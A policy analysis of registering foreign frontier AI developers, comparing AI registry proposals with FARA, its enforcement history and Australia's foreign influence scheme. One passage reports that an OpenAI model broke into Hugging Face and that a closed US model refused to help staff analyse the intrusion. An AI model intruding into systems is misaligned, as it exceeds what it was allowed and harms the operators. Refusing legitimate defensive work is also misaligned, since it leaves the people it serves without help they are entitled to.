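# Registering Foreign Frontier AI Developers: What Existing Registers Show About Security and Oversight

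## What it would mean to register a foreign AI developer

A register is an official list that people or companies must join if they do something a government wants to track. Governments keep registers of companies, drug factories, pesticides and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Since 2023 several writers have proposed registers for frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". Laws usually define such models by the computing power used to train them.

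In 2023, proposals to register AI developers used OpenAI's GPT-4 as their yardstick. By the summer of 2026, American companies were widely using Chinese models, and US officials, including House investigators, wanted to know how far those models had spread. An obvious precedent for registering foreign developers is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political and publicity work in the United States for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department. What a government would learn from a similar register of foreign AI developers would depend on how it designed the register and on how foreign models reach their users, which often happens without the developer's involvement.

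### The parts of a register

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) reviews registers in other industries before proposing one for AI. The European Union's chemicals register, REACH, shows the main parts of a register. Companies must register if they make a chemical in the EU or import it, in amounts of at least one tonne a year. They file the chemical's identity, its uses, and data on safety and toxicity. The public may read the classification and labelling, while the full composition and the manufacturing process stay confidential. The European Chemicals Agency and the member states evaluate the filings. A register also needs a penalty for companies that fail to register. For Britain's register of overseas entities, the penalty is a fixed fine, a daily fine that runs until the company complies, or both.

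REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires importers to register chemicals made abroad. If a company in Rotterdam imports a solvent from Shanghai, the authorities can fine that company. Foreign AI models often have no such importer.

How much a government learns from a register probably depends most on whether anyone checks the entries. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, inspectors confirm what laboratories disclose and officials run background checks on key staff. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is far less demanding, and McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory. Without inspections, a government has only the company's own account, and it can penalize a lie only if the lie is discovered.

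### Agents, developers, models and licences

Suppose a fictional company called Beihu trains frontier models in Hangzhou and has no office in the United States. "Registering Beihu" could mean several things.

Under a law like FARA, the registrant is an agent inside the country, such as a Washington public-relations firm that Beihu hires. Beihu is the foreign principal, the party the agent acts for. If Beihu hires no agent, nobody has to register.

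A developer register lists Beihu itself, with its legal name, its address and the people in charge. The law may also require Beihu to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the country who answers to the regulator. Such a register would be short. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of US firms making frontier systems at five to ten, with each system costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A short register is easy to keep current, but it gives a government little information about what any one of Beihu's models can do.

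A model register has an entry for each model, with details such as its training data and test results. But models are hard to count. OpenAI described GPT-3 on publication as a family of eight models, and McKernon and colleagues found that the name had since come to cover at least fifty. They propose letting a developer file in full for the most capable members of a family and only name the rest, until a new version exceeds the old ones by something like 20% in size, computing power or training data. This works while one developer controls the family. If Beihu lets others train its model further, the makers of those derivative models may never have heard of the register.

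Under a licence, the state decides who may release a model and can take it off the market if the holder breaks the conditions. Under a register, the state only requires the developer to give it information. McKernon and colleagues want to keep the two separate because they consider safety tests for AI too immature to support a licence. In practice, the distinction does not always hold. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to China, where regulators began withholding approval under what had started as a light filing duty. In the United States, Congress had passed no licensing law by August 2026, when ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

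### Four routes into a country

Beihu releases a new model. It can reach an American user in four ways.

Beihu can offer hosted access, which means it runs the model on its own servers in China and sells access through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. If a student in Ohio opens an account and asks the model a question, the question goes to Beihu's servers.

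Beihu can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and Beihu doesn't need to know who they are. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts a case from that summer. After an OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the site's staff asked a closed US model to help analyse the intrusion, and it refused. They instead ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese start-up Z.ai, on their own infrastructure, which required no contact with Z.ai.

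A US cloud firm can take the same weights and rent out access to the model. The student's questions then go to a data centre in Virginia, and the cloud firm bills her. A host in Singapore or Frankfurt could offer her the same service.

A software company in Denver might build Beihu's model into a program that insurers use to sort claims. The company may get the model through the API, by download or from the cloud firm. The insurers see the Denver company's brand and, unless the company tells them, have no easy way to learn the product's provenance, meaning which base model, developer and country its AI comes from.

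The cloud firm and the Denver company are both intermediaries, since they stand between Beihu and the user. The information that a government would want sits in a different place each time:

| Route | Who knows the users | Can Beihu cut them off? | Who inside the US could file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beihu's own app or API | Beihu | Yes | Nobody, unless Beihu appoints a representative |
| Downloaded weights | Only the users themselves | No | Each user |
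| Cloud host | The host | No, once the host has the weights | The host, if it is a US firm |
| Product built on the model | The product's maker | Only if the product calls Beihu's API | The product's maker |

Real developers open several routes to a model in quick succession. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. It made the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, available through its API on October 23. Willison (2026), a programmer who tried the model that day, reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had promised to release the full weights by November 4, and the company kept that promise. A regulator who wanted to act while Moonshot still controlled all access would have had eleven days for K3 and twelve for K3.1 Pro.

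### How close the Chinese models are

On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), measures the lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, or 52 days if measured at the API launch. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so a US company that wants the strongest model it can run on its own machines has a reason to pick a Chinese one.

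The Chinese models are further behind on other measures. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Government testers had found a wide gap in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British and American AI institutes, which included a benchmark of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

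The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from earlier in 2026, put open models from all countries four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose data outsiders cannot see, so public scores may overstate the models' abilities. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which goes back to 2023, showed Chinese models trailing by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Raschka's three-month gap would be shorter than any in Epoch's index, though the two indexes are not the same. Even with the larger figures, a downloadable Chinese model could do by the end of 2026 roughly what the best public American model could do early that year.

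### The registry proposals

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a short commentary from July 2023, set the pattern (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). It proposed that each country choose a threshold near or slightly above GPT-4. Developers of models beyond that threshold would have to describe, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. A secure office in a department such as Commerce or Energy could run the American register. It would be illegal for customers as well as developers to deploy or use an unregistered model.

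Hadfield was also a co-author of the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, which works the idea out at length. It would make a developer register before giving the public access. As an example of a trigger, the authors suggest any one of these: 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, 10¹⁴ tokens (word fragments) of training data, or 10¹² parameters active while the model runs. A far lower figure of 10²³ operations would apply to models with a bent for dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer would confirm or update its entry twice a year. It would file:

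- who the developer is, with a legal name, an address and emergency contacts
- how much of the model is open
- the number of parameters
- computing power used in training and afterwards
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the architecture, in outline
- the hardware, in general terms
- security standards that protect the model
- the developer's own test results, and how it got them
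- what the model is for
- how the developer monitors the model after release

Almost all of this would stay confidential. The public could look up only whether a given model was on the register. Developers who failed to file would face a fine, perhaps a share of annual turnover, but the proposal relies more on a duty for business customers to check that the models they use are registered. It compares this duty to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to establish who their clients are.

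The scheme is hard to apply to a foreign developer. Whether the duty applies may depend on how much computing power went into training the model, a figure only the developer has. Anyone with the weights of Kimi K3 can count its 2.8 trillion parameters, but outsiders can only estimate the computing power used to train it. A fine on turnover would have little effect on Beihu if it had no American assets. The duty on customers can be enforced, because the cloud firm in Virginia and the software company in Denver are within reach of a US court. McKernon and colleagues expect this duty to work best between businesses and see little use in pursuing individual users, so it would miss many of the people who download weights.

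The same duty can turn the register into a market-access condition, a rule that a company may not sell in a country until it has met a requirement. For an American developer, filing is paperwork, but if Beihu declines to file, its American customers must stop using its models. Although both proposals disclaim licensing, the effect on a foreign company that will not deal with the US government is much like being refused a licence.

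Neither proposal singles out foreign developers. McKernon and colleagues mention nationality only in passing, listing "foreign ownership percentage" as an optional extra. The bills in Congress seem to take a similar approach, judging by the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has since been revised. It defines a frontier developer by computing power, again 10²⁶ operations, and a large one by revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. An entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" can be covered wherever it is based. The bill would license the outside organisations that verify developers' safety work, rather than the developers themselves.

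Nobody appears to have proposed a register for foreign AI developers alone. A web search found no such proposal, though it could easily have missed a speech or a news report. Just Security's account of the measures that US officials floated after Kimi K3 doesn't include a register either. It mentions export controls, an emergency declaration to restrict transactions, a ban in government systems, warning letters, informal pressure, and disclosure requirements, the closest of these to registration.

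### Two claims about registration

Supporters say that registration gives governments knowledge they lack. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues wrote that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about these models, and that a register would show who was building them and who was responsible for their use. McKernon and colleagues use the term "regulatory visibility" for what a government knows, and can check, about models, their developers and their use. Hadfield and colleagues also expected that companies evading such a light requirement would mark themselves out for scrutiny. That inference is weaker for a foreign company such as Beihu, which might ignore an American register simply because it does no business in America under its own name.

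The two institutes published their test results for Kimi K3 a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot published the weights, with no register in place. So a government can measure a foreign model's capabilities without registering its developer. Tests cannot reveal the training data or the developer's security practices, and a truthful filing might add something there. US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model to copy its abilities, which Moonshot denied. If a register had required Moonshot to state the origin of its training data, the company would presumably have repeated the denial, but would have faced a penalty if it was false. The required fields also would not show how many Americans use a model or which products contain it, since "major model clients" is only an optional field.

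The opposing view is that registering foreign developers would mostly signal disapproval and divide markets. Those who hold it have so far argued against bans. In the summer of 2026, 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models and to preserve American builders' access to them, with "proportionate safeguards". Just Security called it "a smokescreen for protectionism" to treat Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as safe. The James Madison Institute worries about registers themselves, for domestic companies as much as foreign ones, because a duty to notify could grow into a requirement to get permission. Even McKernon and colleagues warn that national registers with different demands would make developers duplicate their work. They suggest that countries recognise one another's registrations,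 but such an agreement between the United States and China seems unlikely.

Whether the charge of protectionism holds depends on whom the register covers. Just Security itself proposes that the government keep any capable model off the US market until it passes safety tests, a far heavier requirement than registration. It considers this fair because American developers would face the same tests. A register only for foreign developers would not meet that standard, even if it required little of them.

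## The US Foreign Agents Registration Act and its enforcement

The United States has kept a register solely for foreign interests since 1938. Congress passed FARA that June, alarmed by Nazi propaganda. A House committee had found that Ivy Lee's firm, one of the biggest in American public relations, worked indirectly for the German government through a Swiss company that employed Lee and was controlled by the German dye industry. Straus (2020) explains in *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)*, a history written for Congress, that lawmakers preferred disclosure to censorship because they wanted to protect free speech. An agent who registers may argue for anything a foreign client likes. Amendments in 1942, 1966 and 1995 moved the law's focus from propaganda to lobbying.

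FARA still works through people like Lee, and foreign companies appear in the register only as their clients.

### Who registers and what they file

FARA applies when a person has a certain tie to a foreign principal and does certain kinds of work for it inside the United States. Employees and representatives have such a tie, as does anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a private person abroad or any company organised under foreign law.

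The Act covers four kinds of work for a foreign principal. The first is political activities, which means trying to sway US officials or the public on policy. The others are publicity, information or political consulting work; raising or handing out money; and representing the principal's interests before US officials.

The registrant files its agreements with the principal, reports its income from the principal and its spending on the principal's behalf, and updates this information every six months. These filings are public, according to the Justice Department's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Fact Sheet* (2019). The registrant must also label any material it distributes for the principal, give the department copies, and keep records that officials can inspect. PolicyRisk (2026), which summarises federal notices, lists the filing fee as $305 per foreign principal every six months.

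A complete filing by a Washington firm that worked for Beihu would show what Beihu paid the firm and what work the firm did. The form has no fields for how Beihu trained its model, what the model can do or how many Americans use it.

Only a wilful violation is a crime, so prosecutors must prove that the agent knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum prison sentence is five years. FARA's text sets the fine at $10,000, but Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026), in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, put it at $250,000 under general federal sentencing law. For other violations, the Justice Department can write letters and ask a court for an order. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, suggested in 1980 and 1990 that the department's FARA Unit should have the power to subpoena documents and impose small fines. In 2020 Congress was still considering bills on access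 to documents.

Three of the law's exemptions matter to a company like Beihu. The first covers "private and nonpolitical" work that furthers genuine trade or commerce. The second covers activities that don't predominantly serve a foreign interest. Under the department's regulations, these can include political work for a foreign corporation, as long as the work directly furthers the corporation's business, no foreign government directs it, and it doesn't directly promote a government's political interests. The third, added in 1995, lets an agent for a private foreign client register instead under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which covers lobbyists in general and requires less detail. This exemption doesn't apply if a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary of the lobbying.

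Reporters often confuse FARA with section 951 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to act in the United States for a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. Section 951 has no register of its own, though registering under FARA counts as notice. It doesn't apply to agents of private companies, and it has an exception for commercial activity. Typical cases involve spying, harassment of dissidents or covert purchases of technology.

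### Does FARA reach Beihu?

Even if Beihu is privately owned, it is a foreign principal because it is a Chinese company. It is harder to identify its agent.

When the student in Ohio uses Beihu's app, nobody in the United States is acting for Beihu. Someone who downloads the weights acts on their own behalf, as does the software company in Denver, which is at most a customer of Beihu. The cloud firm in Virginia has no obligation to Beihu if it took the weights from a public site. A contract that let Beihu dictate how the firm offered and promoted the model might create the agency relationship the Act requires, but most hosts of open weights need no such contract.

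If Beihu hired a sales representative in San Jose to pitch the model to a federal agency, she would be its representative and would represent its interests before US officials. She would have to register unless an exemption applied, and one almost certainly would, because the FARA Unit has exempted comparable work for a foreign arms maker. In January 2025 the unit considered an American company that planned to gather market intelligence for a private foreign arms manufacturer, monitor legislation and arrange meetings with federal buyers. It found that the work fell into several of the listed categories but exempted it as private, nonpolitical marketing.

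That opinion is one of 17 from October 2024 to June 2025 that a law firm found on the department's website in the autumn of 2025. The department then took them down. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* sets out the facts and reasoning of each. The unit told six of the 17 applicants to register, and none of the six was helping a private foreign company sell its products to Americans. The opinions show how the unit thinks, but they depend on facts the applicants supplied and they aren't court precedents. Five of them come close to some version of Beihu:

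| Date | Planned work | Must register? | Closest version of Beihu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 31, 2025 | Marketing for a private foreign arms maker | No | A private Beihu with a US sales representative |
| October 15, 2024 | A job at a majority state-owned aerospace company, promoting use of its launch site | No | The same representative after the state buys a majority |
| October 28, 2024 | Cultural and educational programmes by the US subsidiary of a state media company | Yes | A subsidiary that spreads the model to serve a state goal |
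| January 29, 2025 | Lobbying and publicity for two US factories planned jointly with a foreign company | No | Lobbying for a joint venture with an American partner |
| October 11, 2024 | Lobbying for a foreign non-profit in ways that favoured one foreign government | Yes | Lobbying that mainly benefits Beijing |

State ownership alone would not determine whether Beihu had to register. The aerospace employee expected to deal with US agencies, but the unit decided that the work would promote a foreign government's interests "only incidentally, if at all". The media subsidiary promised non-political programmes for emigrants, yet the unit told it to register, largely because the foreign government used the parent company for "strategic goals" such as drawing emigrants home and attracting investment. A state-owned Beihu that sold API access for profit would be more like the aerospace company.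 Its situation would be closer to the media subsidiary's if the Chinese government paid its US subsidiary to get the model into American schools. Mayer Brown also notes that when the unit granted exemptions, it often remarked that the state did not own the company, so a state-owned Beihu should expect more questions.

If Beihu paid a Washington firm to lobby against a ban on Chinese models, that would be political activity, so the exemption for nonpolitical trade would not apply. The firm could still claim that it was only furthering Beihu's business, but that argument has become riskier because, since 2023, the FARA unit has asked whether work mainly serves any foreign interest, including a private company's. The firm could probably still use the lobbyists' exemption and appear in the ordinary lobbying register instead, unless the Justice Department decided that the Chinese government, rather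 than Beihu, had the most to gain.

So FARA would probably never record the ordinary sale of a foreign model under any of the four routes. Britain's newer scheme has a tier that can cover commercial activity, but FARA has no equivalent.

### The Cruz letter

The best-known attempt to apply FARA to AI was a letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent to Attorney General Merrick Garland on November 21, 2024, about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit research institute. *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, summarises the letter. Cruz alleged that the Centre had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco on safety tests for AI models, answered federal requests for comment, testified to a Senate forum on AI and sent staff to lobby policymakers, all without registering. The Centre had an American branch, but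 Cruz called it a shell with a virtual office, controlled by foreign directors. He asked for the department's records on the Centre by December 12.

The later opinions suggest how such a case might go. In October 2024 the unit told an American non-profit to register because it planned a conference abroad with a foreign partner and would pay the travel costs of US policymakers. In June 2025 the unit exempted another American non-profit with close ties to a foreign organisation, partly because the non-profit pursued its own mission on problems inside the United States. The outcome for the Centre would depend on who really ran the American branch. The Centre had more reason to worry about FARA than Beihu's sales representative would, because it wanted to influence policy and she only wants to sell a model.

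FARA's breadth is also the main constitutional objection to it. In 1951 prosecutors indicted the Peace Information Center, an anti-nuclear group chaired by the writer W.E.B. Du Bois, for failing to register. In March 2025 the Knight Institute, which litigates on free speech, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief in the case of Sue Mi Terry, a policy analyst accused of working for South Korea. They argued, according to the Knight Institute's *United States v. Terry*, that FARA's terms could cover journalists, media organisations and non-profits with almost any foreign connection. A register limited to companies that sell AI models would be less open to this objection, though the companies might still object to being forced to disclose information.

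### Eight decades of enforcement

FARA.us, a site run by lawyers at Caplin & Drysdale, counts the criminal cases this way:

| Period | Cases | People and organisations charged | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second World War era | 19 | 61 | 36 convicted, 9 acquitted, 3 hung juries, 13 with charges dropped |
| 1946–1966 | 12 | 27 | 13 convicted, 1 acquitted, 11 with charges dropped, 1 dismissal, 1 fled |
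| 1967–1987 | 2 | Not given | No FARA convictions |
| 1988–2018 | 10 | 11 | 10 convictions or guilty pleas, 1 with charges dropped |

Four of the ten cases in the last row date from 2018, which leaves about eight in the half-century before it. Prosecutions were rare partly because the 1966 amendments let the department ask courts for civil orders, and for a while it did so instead of prosecuting. But after two failed attempts to win civil penalties in the early 1990s, the FARA Unit sought no court orders between 1992 and 2016.

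The number of registered firms peaked in the late 1980s and fell sharply in the mid-1990s. The Justice Department introduced filing fees in 1993, but FARA.us links the drop mainly to the 1995 exemption for lobbyists. Many agents apparently switched to the less demanding lobbying register as soon as they could. By 2010 the FARA Unit was adding only 45 new registrants a year.

A 2016 audit by the department's Inspector General found that the department had no overall strategy for enforcing FARA. FBI agents had complained that headquarters made it too hard to bring charges under the law, and officials in different parts of the department disagreed about what it was for. The audit made 14 recommendations, including that the unit publish its advisory opinions. The unit also inspected only 14 or 15 registrants a year from 2010 to 2018, although it added 69 new ones in 2016 alone.

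### The surge after 2016

Russian interference in the 2016 election changed the department's priorities. In 2018 prosecutors charged more than twenty people and entities with violations involving FARA, which the department said was more than in the previous fifty years combined. That count is broader than the one in the table because it covers charges, not just resolved cases, and it includes a Russian accused of conspiring to obstruct the law's administration. Covington's *A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) reports several dozen criminal charges since the audit.

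Registrations rose as well. By late September 2019 the unit had 93 new registrants for the year and expected 140, about twice the 2016 figure. It also had 199 new foreign principals, compared with 143 in all of 2016. The law firm Skadden registered late for its work for Ukraine and paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The unit carried out 20 inspections in 2019, a few more than before.

The prosecutions also exposed false or incomplete entries. Bijan Rafiekian's consulting firm, which worked on a campaign against a Turkish cleric living in the United States, registered late and named a Dutch company as its only foreign principal. Prosecutors said Turkish officials had approved the budget. A jury convicted Rafiekian, a judge threw out the verdict, an appeals court restored it, and the Justice Department dropped the charges in 2023. Imaad Zuberi, a political fundraiser who lobbied for Sri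 Lanka, registered only after an investigation began, and his filing contained false statements.

The consultant Barry Bennett had properly registered his firm as an agent of Qatar's embassy. But he also helped set up a company called Yemen Watch, which ran a $773,000 publicity campaign against Saudi Arabia and did not appear in the firm's filings. In all three cases the register held an entry, but only a criminal investigation revealed what was wrong with it. If Beihu filed a false entry, US investigators would be unable to reach most of the evidence because it would be in Hangzhou.

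### Two civil cases

Russia's state media agency Rossiya Segodnya broadcast its Sputnik radio programmes in Washington through RM Broadcasting, a Florida company that bought airtime on a local station and resold it. When the Justice Department told RM to register, the company went to court, arguing that it was only a reseller. The department counterclaimed, and in May 2019 a federal judge ruled that RM was a foreign agent because its contract put the broadcasts under Rossiya Segodnya's direction or control. The ruling was the department's first civil victory under FARA since 1991.

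An American cloud firm that resells access to a foreign model somewhat resembles RM, since it also passes on content that someone abroad controls. If its contract required it to offer the model unaltered and on the developer's terms, the department could cite the RM case. But the commercial exemption was little help to RM because Rossiya Segodnya was a state enterprise and its product was political broadcasting. A host that sold a private developer's model to programmers would have a much better claim to the exemption. When a host only downloads the weights, there is no contract for a court to examine. Firms that resell hosted access also raise problems that have more to do with hidden customers than with FARA.

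The case against Steve Wynn, a casino owner, depended on timing. The Justice Department said that in 2017, at the request of a Chinese security official, he had pressed the first Trump administration to send a Chinese dissident back to China. Wynn denied being an agent. The department didn't prosecute him, but in 2022, years after the alleged work had ended, it sued for an order that would make him register.

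In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Wynn without deciding whether he had been an agent. The court relied on its 1987 decision in a criminal case, which held that the five-year limit on prosecution runs from the agent's last act for the principal, because the duty to register ends when the agent stops acting for the principal. Any duty Wynn had had was therefore over, and a court could not enforce it. The full court declined to rehear the case in December 2024. The ruling does not bind other circuits, but it applies in Washington, where much of the country's lobbying takes place.

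If Beihu hired a firm for six weeks to defeat a bill and then ended the contract, the department could not afterwards sue to make the firm file. It could prosecute within five years if it could prove the firm broke the law wilfully. It could also offer to defer prosecution in return for corrected filings and a fine, as it did with Bennett, who paid $100,000. Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a bill that would let the Attorney General order former agents to register for past work. The bill was in committee in spring 2026.

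### The retreat of 2025

In a memo on February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She directed the FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had supplied many of the investigations. That summer, prosecutors cited the memo when they asked a court to drop the foreign-agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman accused of taking bribes to favour Azerbaijan. President Trump later pardoned him on the remaining charges.

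Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Danilewitz and colleagues see a return to the dormant years before 2016 and found no significant new FARA prosecution in 2025. Mayer Brown points out that the department kept pursuing most of the cases it had inherited and argues that the Cuellar dismissal may say more about the prosecution of elected officials than about FARA. Both accounts fit what followed. The older cases moved on, with mixed results:

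- Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, stood trial for acting on China's behalf. The jury deadlocked on every count in December 2025, and the court set jury selection for a retrial for January 18, 2027.
- David Rivera, a former Florida congressman, had a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company. In May 2026 a jury convicted him of failing to register, conspiracy and money laundering.
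- Sue Mi Terry's case ended weeks before trial. On October 13, 2026, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after 12 months if she limits her travel and her contacts with South Korea's government. She acknowledged accepting handbags worth more than $9,200, 19 restaurant meals and $37,000 for a programme she ran, but admitted no wrongdoing. The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026) reports that the department gave no reason beyond the interests of both sides.

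Prosecutors continued to use section 951 regularly. In May 2026 a jury convicted Lu Jianwang of acting as a Chinese agent after prosecutors accused him of running an unofficial police station in Manhattan's Chinatown. The socialist weekly The Militant reports in *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026) that in August an appeals court upheld the convictions of four activists for conspiring to act as Russian agents. The article calls this a FARA case, but prosecutors brought the charge under section 951.

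On November 18 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a Russian national, Igor D'iu, over an alleged scheme to watch and gather information on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. The charges include stalking and identity-document fraud (*Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*, 2026). If the allegations are true, no registration rule for AI companies would have revealed the scheme.

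Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of September 2025 told the FBI's terrorism task forces to look for FARA violations among non-profits and people with foreign ties who might be supporting political violence. On September 16, 2026, the Justice Department issued a public reminder of the penalties for unregistered agents, which the hosts of a Just Security podcast considered unusual. The notice warned of "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" and, according to Everything-PR's *DOJ FARA Warning* (2026), listed public demonstrations among the activities covered. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* suggested that the notice might signal more enforcement. If so, protest groups and their funders seem more likely targets than companies that sell software.

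### Proposed changes and the state laws

The Justice Department has been trying to rewrite its FARA regulations since 2021. A January 2025 proposal would have narrowed the commercial exemptions. Work currently loses the exemption for private trade only if it "directly" promotes a foreign government's interests, and the department wanted to delete that word. This could have mattered a great deal for a state-owned Beihu, because almost any sale by a national champion arguably helps its government indirectly.

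The department now seems to be reversing direction. In August 2026 it announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals, and that the rule should widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use. Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) notes that the department gave no publication date.

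The PAID OFF Act, a bill that Senator John Cornyn introduced in Congress with support from both parties, would remove the commercial and lobbying exemptions for agents of companies that a country of concern, such as China or Russia, owns or controls. The change would last five years unless Congress renewed it. Cornyn first attached the proposal to a defence bill in 2025, but the version that became law left it out, and the separate bill went to committee.

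If Beihu were state-controlled, its San Jose representative would probably have to register under the PAID OFF Act. If Beihu were private, the department would first have to show that the Chinese state controlled it, and ownership records might not be enough to prove that. Even if she registered, her filing would cover her work and pay, and the bill adds no questions about models.

Texas, Nebraska, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma enacted their own foreign-agent registration laws in 2025, aimed at countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Their penalties vary widely. Arkansas can fine a violator $500, or $2,000 if the violation is wilful, and lets anyone file a complaint. Nebraska's civil penalty goes up to $50,000, and in Oklahoma a wilful violation can bring five years in prison. The Nebraska Attorney General's *FATARA Semi-Annual Report* (2026) lists registered agents by adversary nation,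 with the money they received and spent. The state also has a public search page.

The Texas law covers anyone who communicates directly with members of the state's legislative or executive branch for a foreign adversary or its client, and it forbids accepting pay from an adversary. Depending on how Texas interprets those terms, a representative who offered Beihu's model to a state agency might have to register in Texas while remaining exempt under federal law. Covington's lawyers think the state laws raise their own constitutional problems. If the laws remain in force, a foreign developer with American staff could face five sets of definitions that were not written with AI in mind.

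### How much compliance is voluntary

FARA's defenders can fairly object that court cases are a poor measure of a disclosure law. Most registrants never face prosecution. A firm signs a foreign client, consults its lawyers, and registers. If the unit learns of an unregistered agent, it can tell the agent to register by sending a determination letter. FARA.us reported in November 2025 that only one such letter appeared to have led to neither a registration nor a lawsuit. The unit had sent it more than five years earlier to AJ+, an American affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

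The register has also stayed in use as the government has pulled back from prosecutions. New registrations rose slightly in 2025, the year of the Bondi memo. Over time the register has collected a good deal of information, all of which journalists and rival lobbyists can read. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* counts 104 registrations for principals in China between 2001 and 2021, and 148 each for Saudi Arabia and Japan.

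The letters are limited evidence because the unit can write only to agents it has found, and nobody knows how many it misses. In 1980, the Government Accountability Office concluded that some active agents had not registered because they wrongly claimed exemptions, did not know about the law or evaded it. Ten years later, it found that many registrants filed late or left out information.

The timing of the registrations also suggests that some people register because they fear prosecution. The number of new registrants grew by about half in the six years to 2016, then was on course to double in three years as the department brought its highest-profile cases. Publicity about Russia may explain some of the faster growth. The small rise in 2025 shows that the habit of registering can outlast the prosecutions by at least a year, though firms also know that a later administration could charge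 them for violations from the previous five years.

Most voluntary compliance with FARA comes from American law firms, lobbyists and publicity agencies. They have offices, licences and reputations to protect, and registering costs them little compared with the fees they earn from foreign clients. A cloud company in Virginia is in much the same position and would probably file if the law required it, but Beihu has none of these reasons to answer a letter.

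## Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme

Australia modelled its register on FARA but made it narrower. The government's first bill, in 2017, covered agents of any foreign company or person, as FARA does. A parliamentary committee feared the effect on ordinary business and civic groups, and Parliament narrowed the bill before passing it. The *Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme Act 2018*, in force since December 10, 2018, applies to people who act for foreign governments, foreign political organisations, or companies and individuals with close ties to either. Whether Beihu counts as a foreign principal in Australia therefore depends on its links to the Chinese state.

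### Who must register, and for what

A company counts as a "foreign government related entity" if a foreign government or political organisation meets any one of these tests:

- it holds more than 15% of the shares or votes
- it can appoint at least 20% of the board
- the directors are accustomed or obliged to follow its wishes
- it has total or substantial control in some other way

A company also counts as a foreign principal if a law or the company's own rules require a director, officer or employee to belong to a foreign political party. Beihu would become a foreign principal if Hangzhou's city government bought 16% of it, though this would be less certain if the city bought the shares through a chain of holding companies.

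Someone who acts for a foreign principal must register if the work takes place in Australia and a substantial purpose of it is to influence federal politics or government. The work can be lobbying, communicating with the public, or distributing money. Lobbying members of parliament for a foreign government must be registered whatever its purpose. A single act is enough to require registration, and so is an agreement to act, even if the person never carries it out. The person has 14 days to apply, needs a separate registration for each principal, and must renew every year. Former Cabinet ministers must register almost anything they do for a foreign principal for the rest of their lives. Other former senior officials have a similar duty for 15 years if they draw on knowledge or contacts from their old job.

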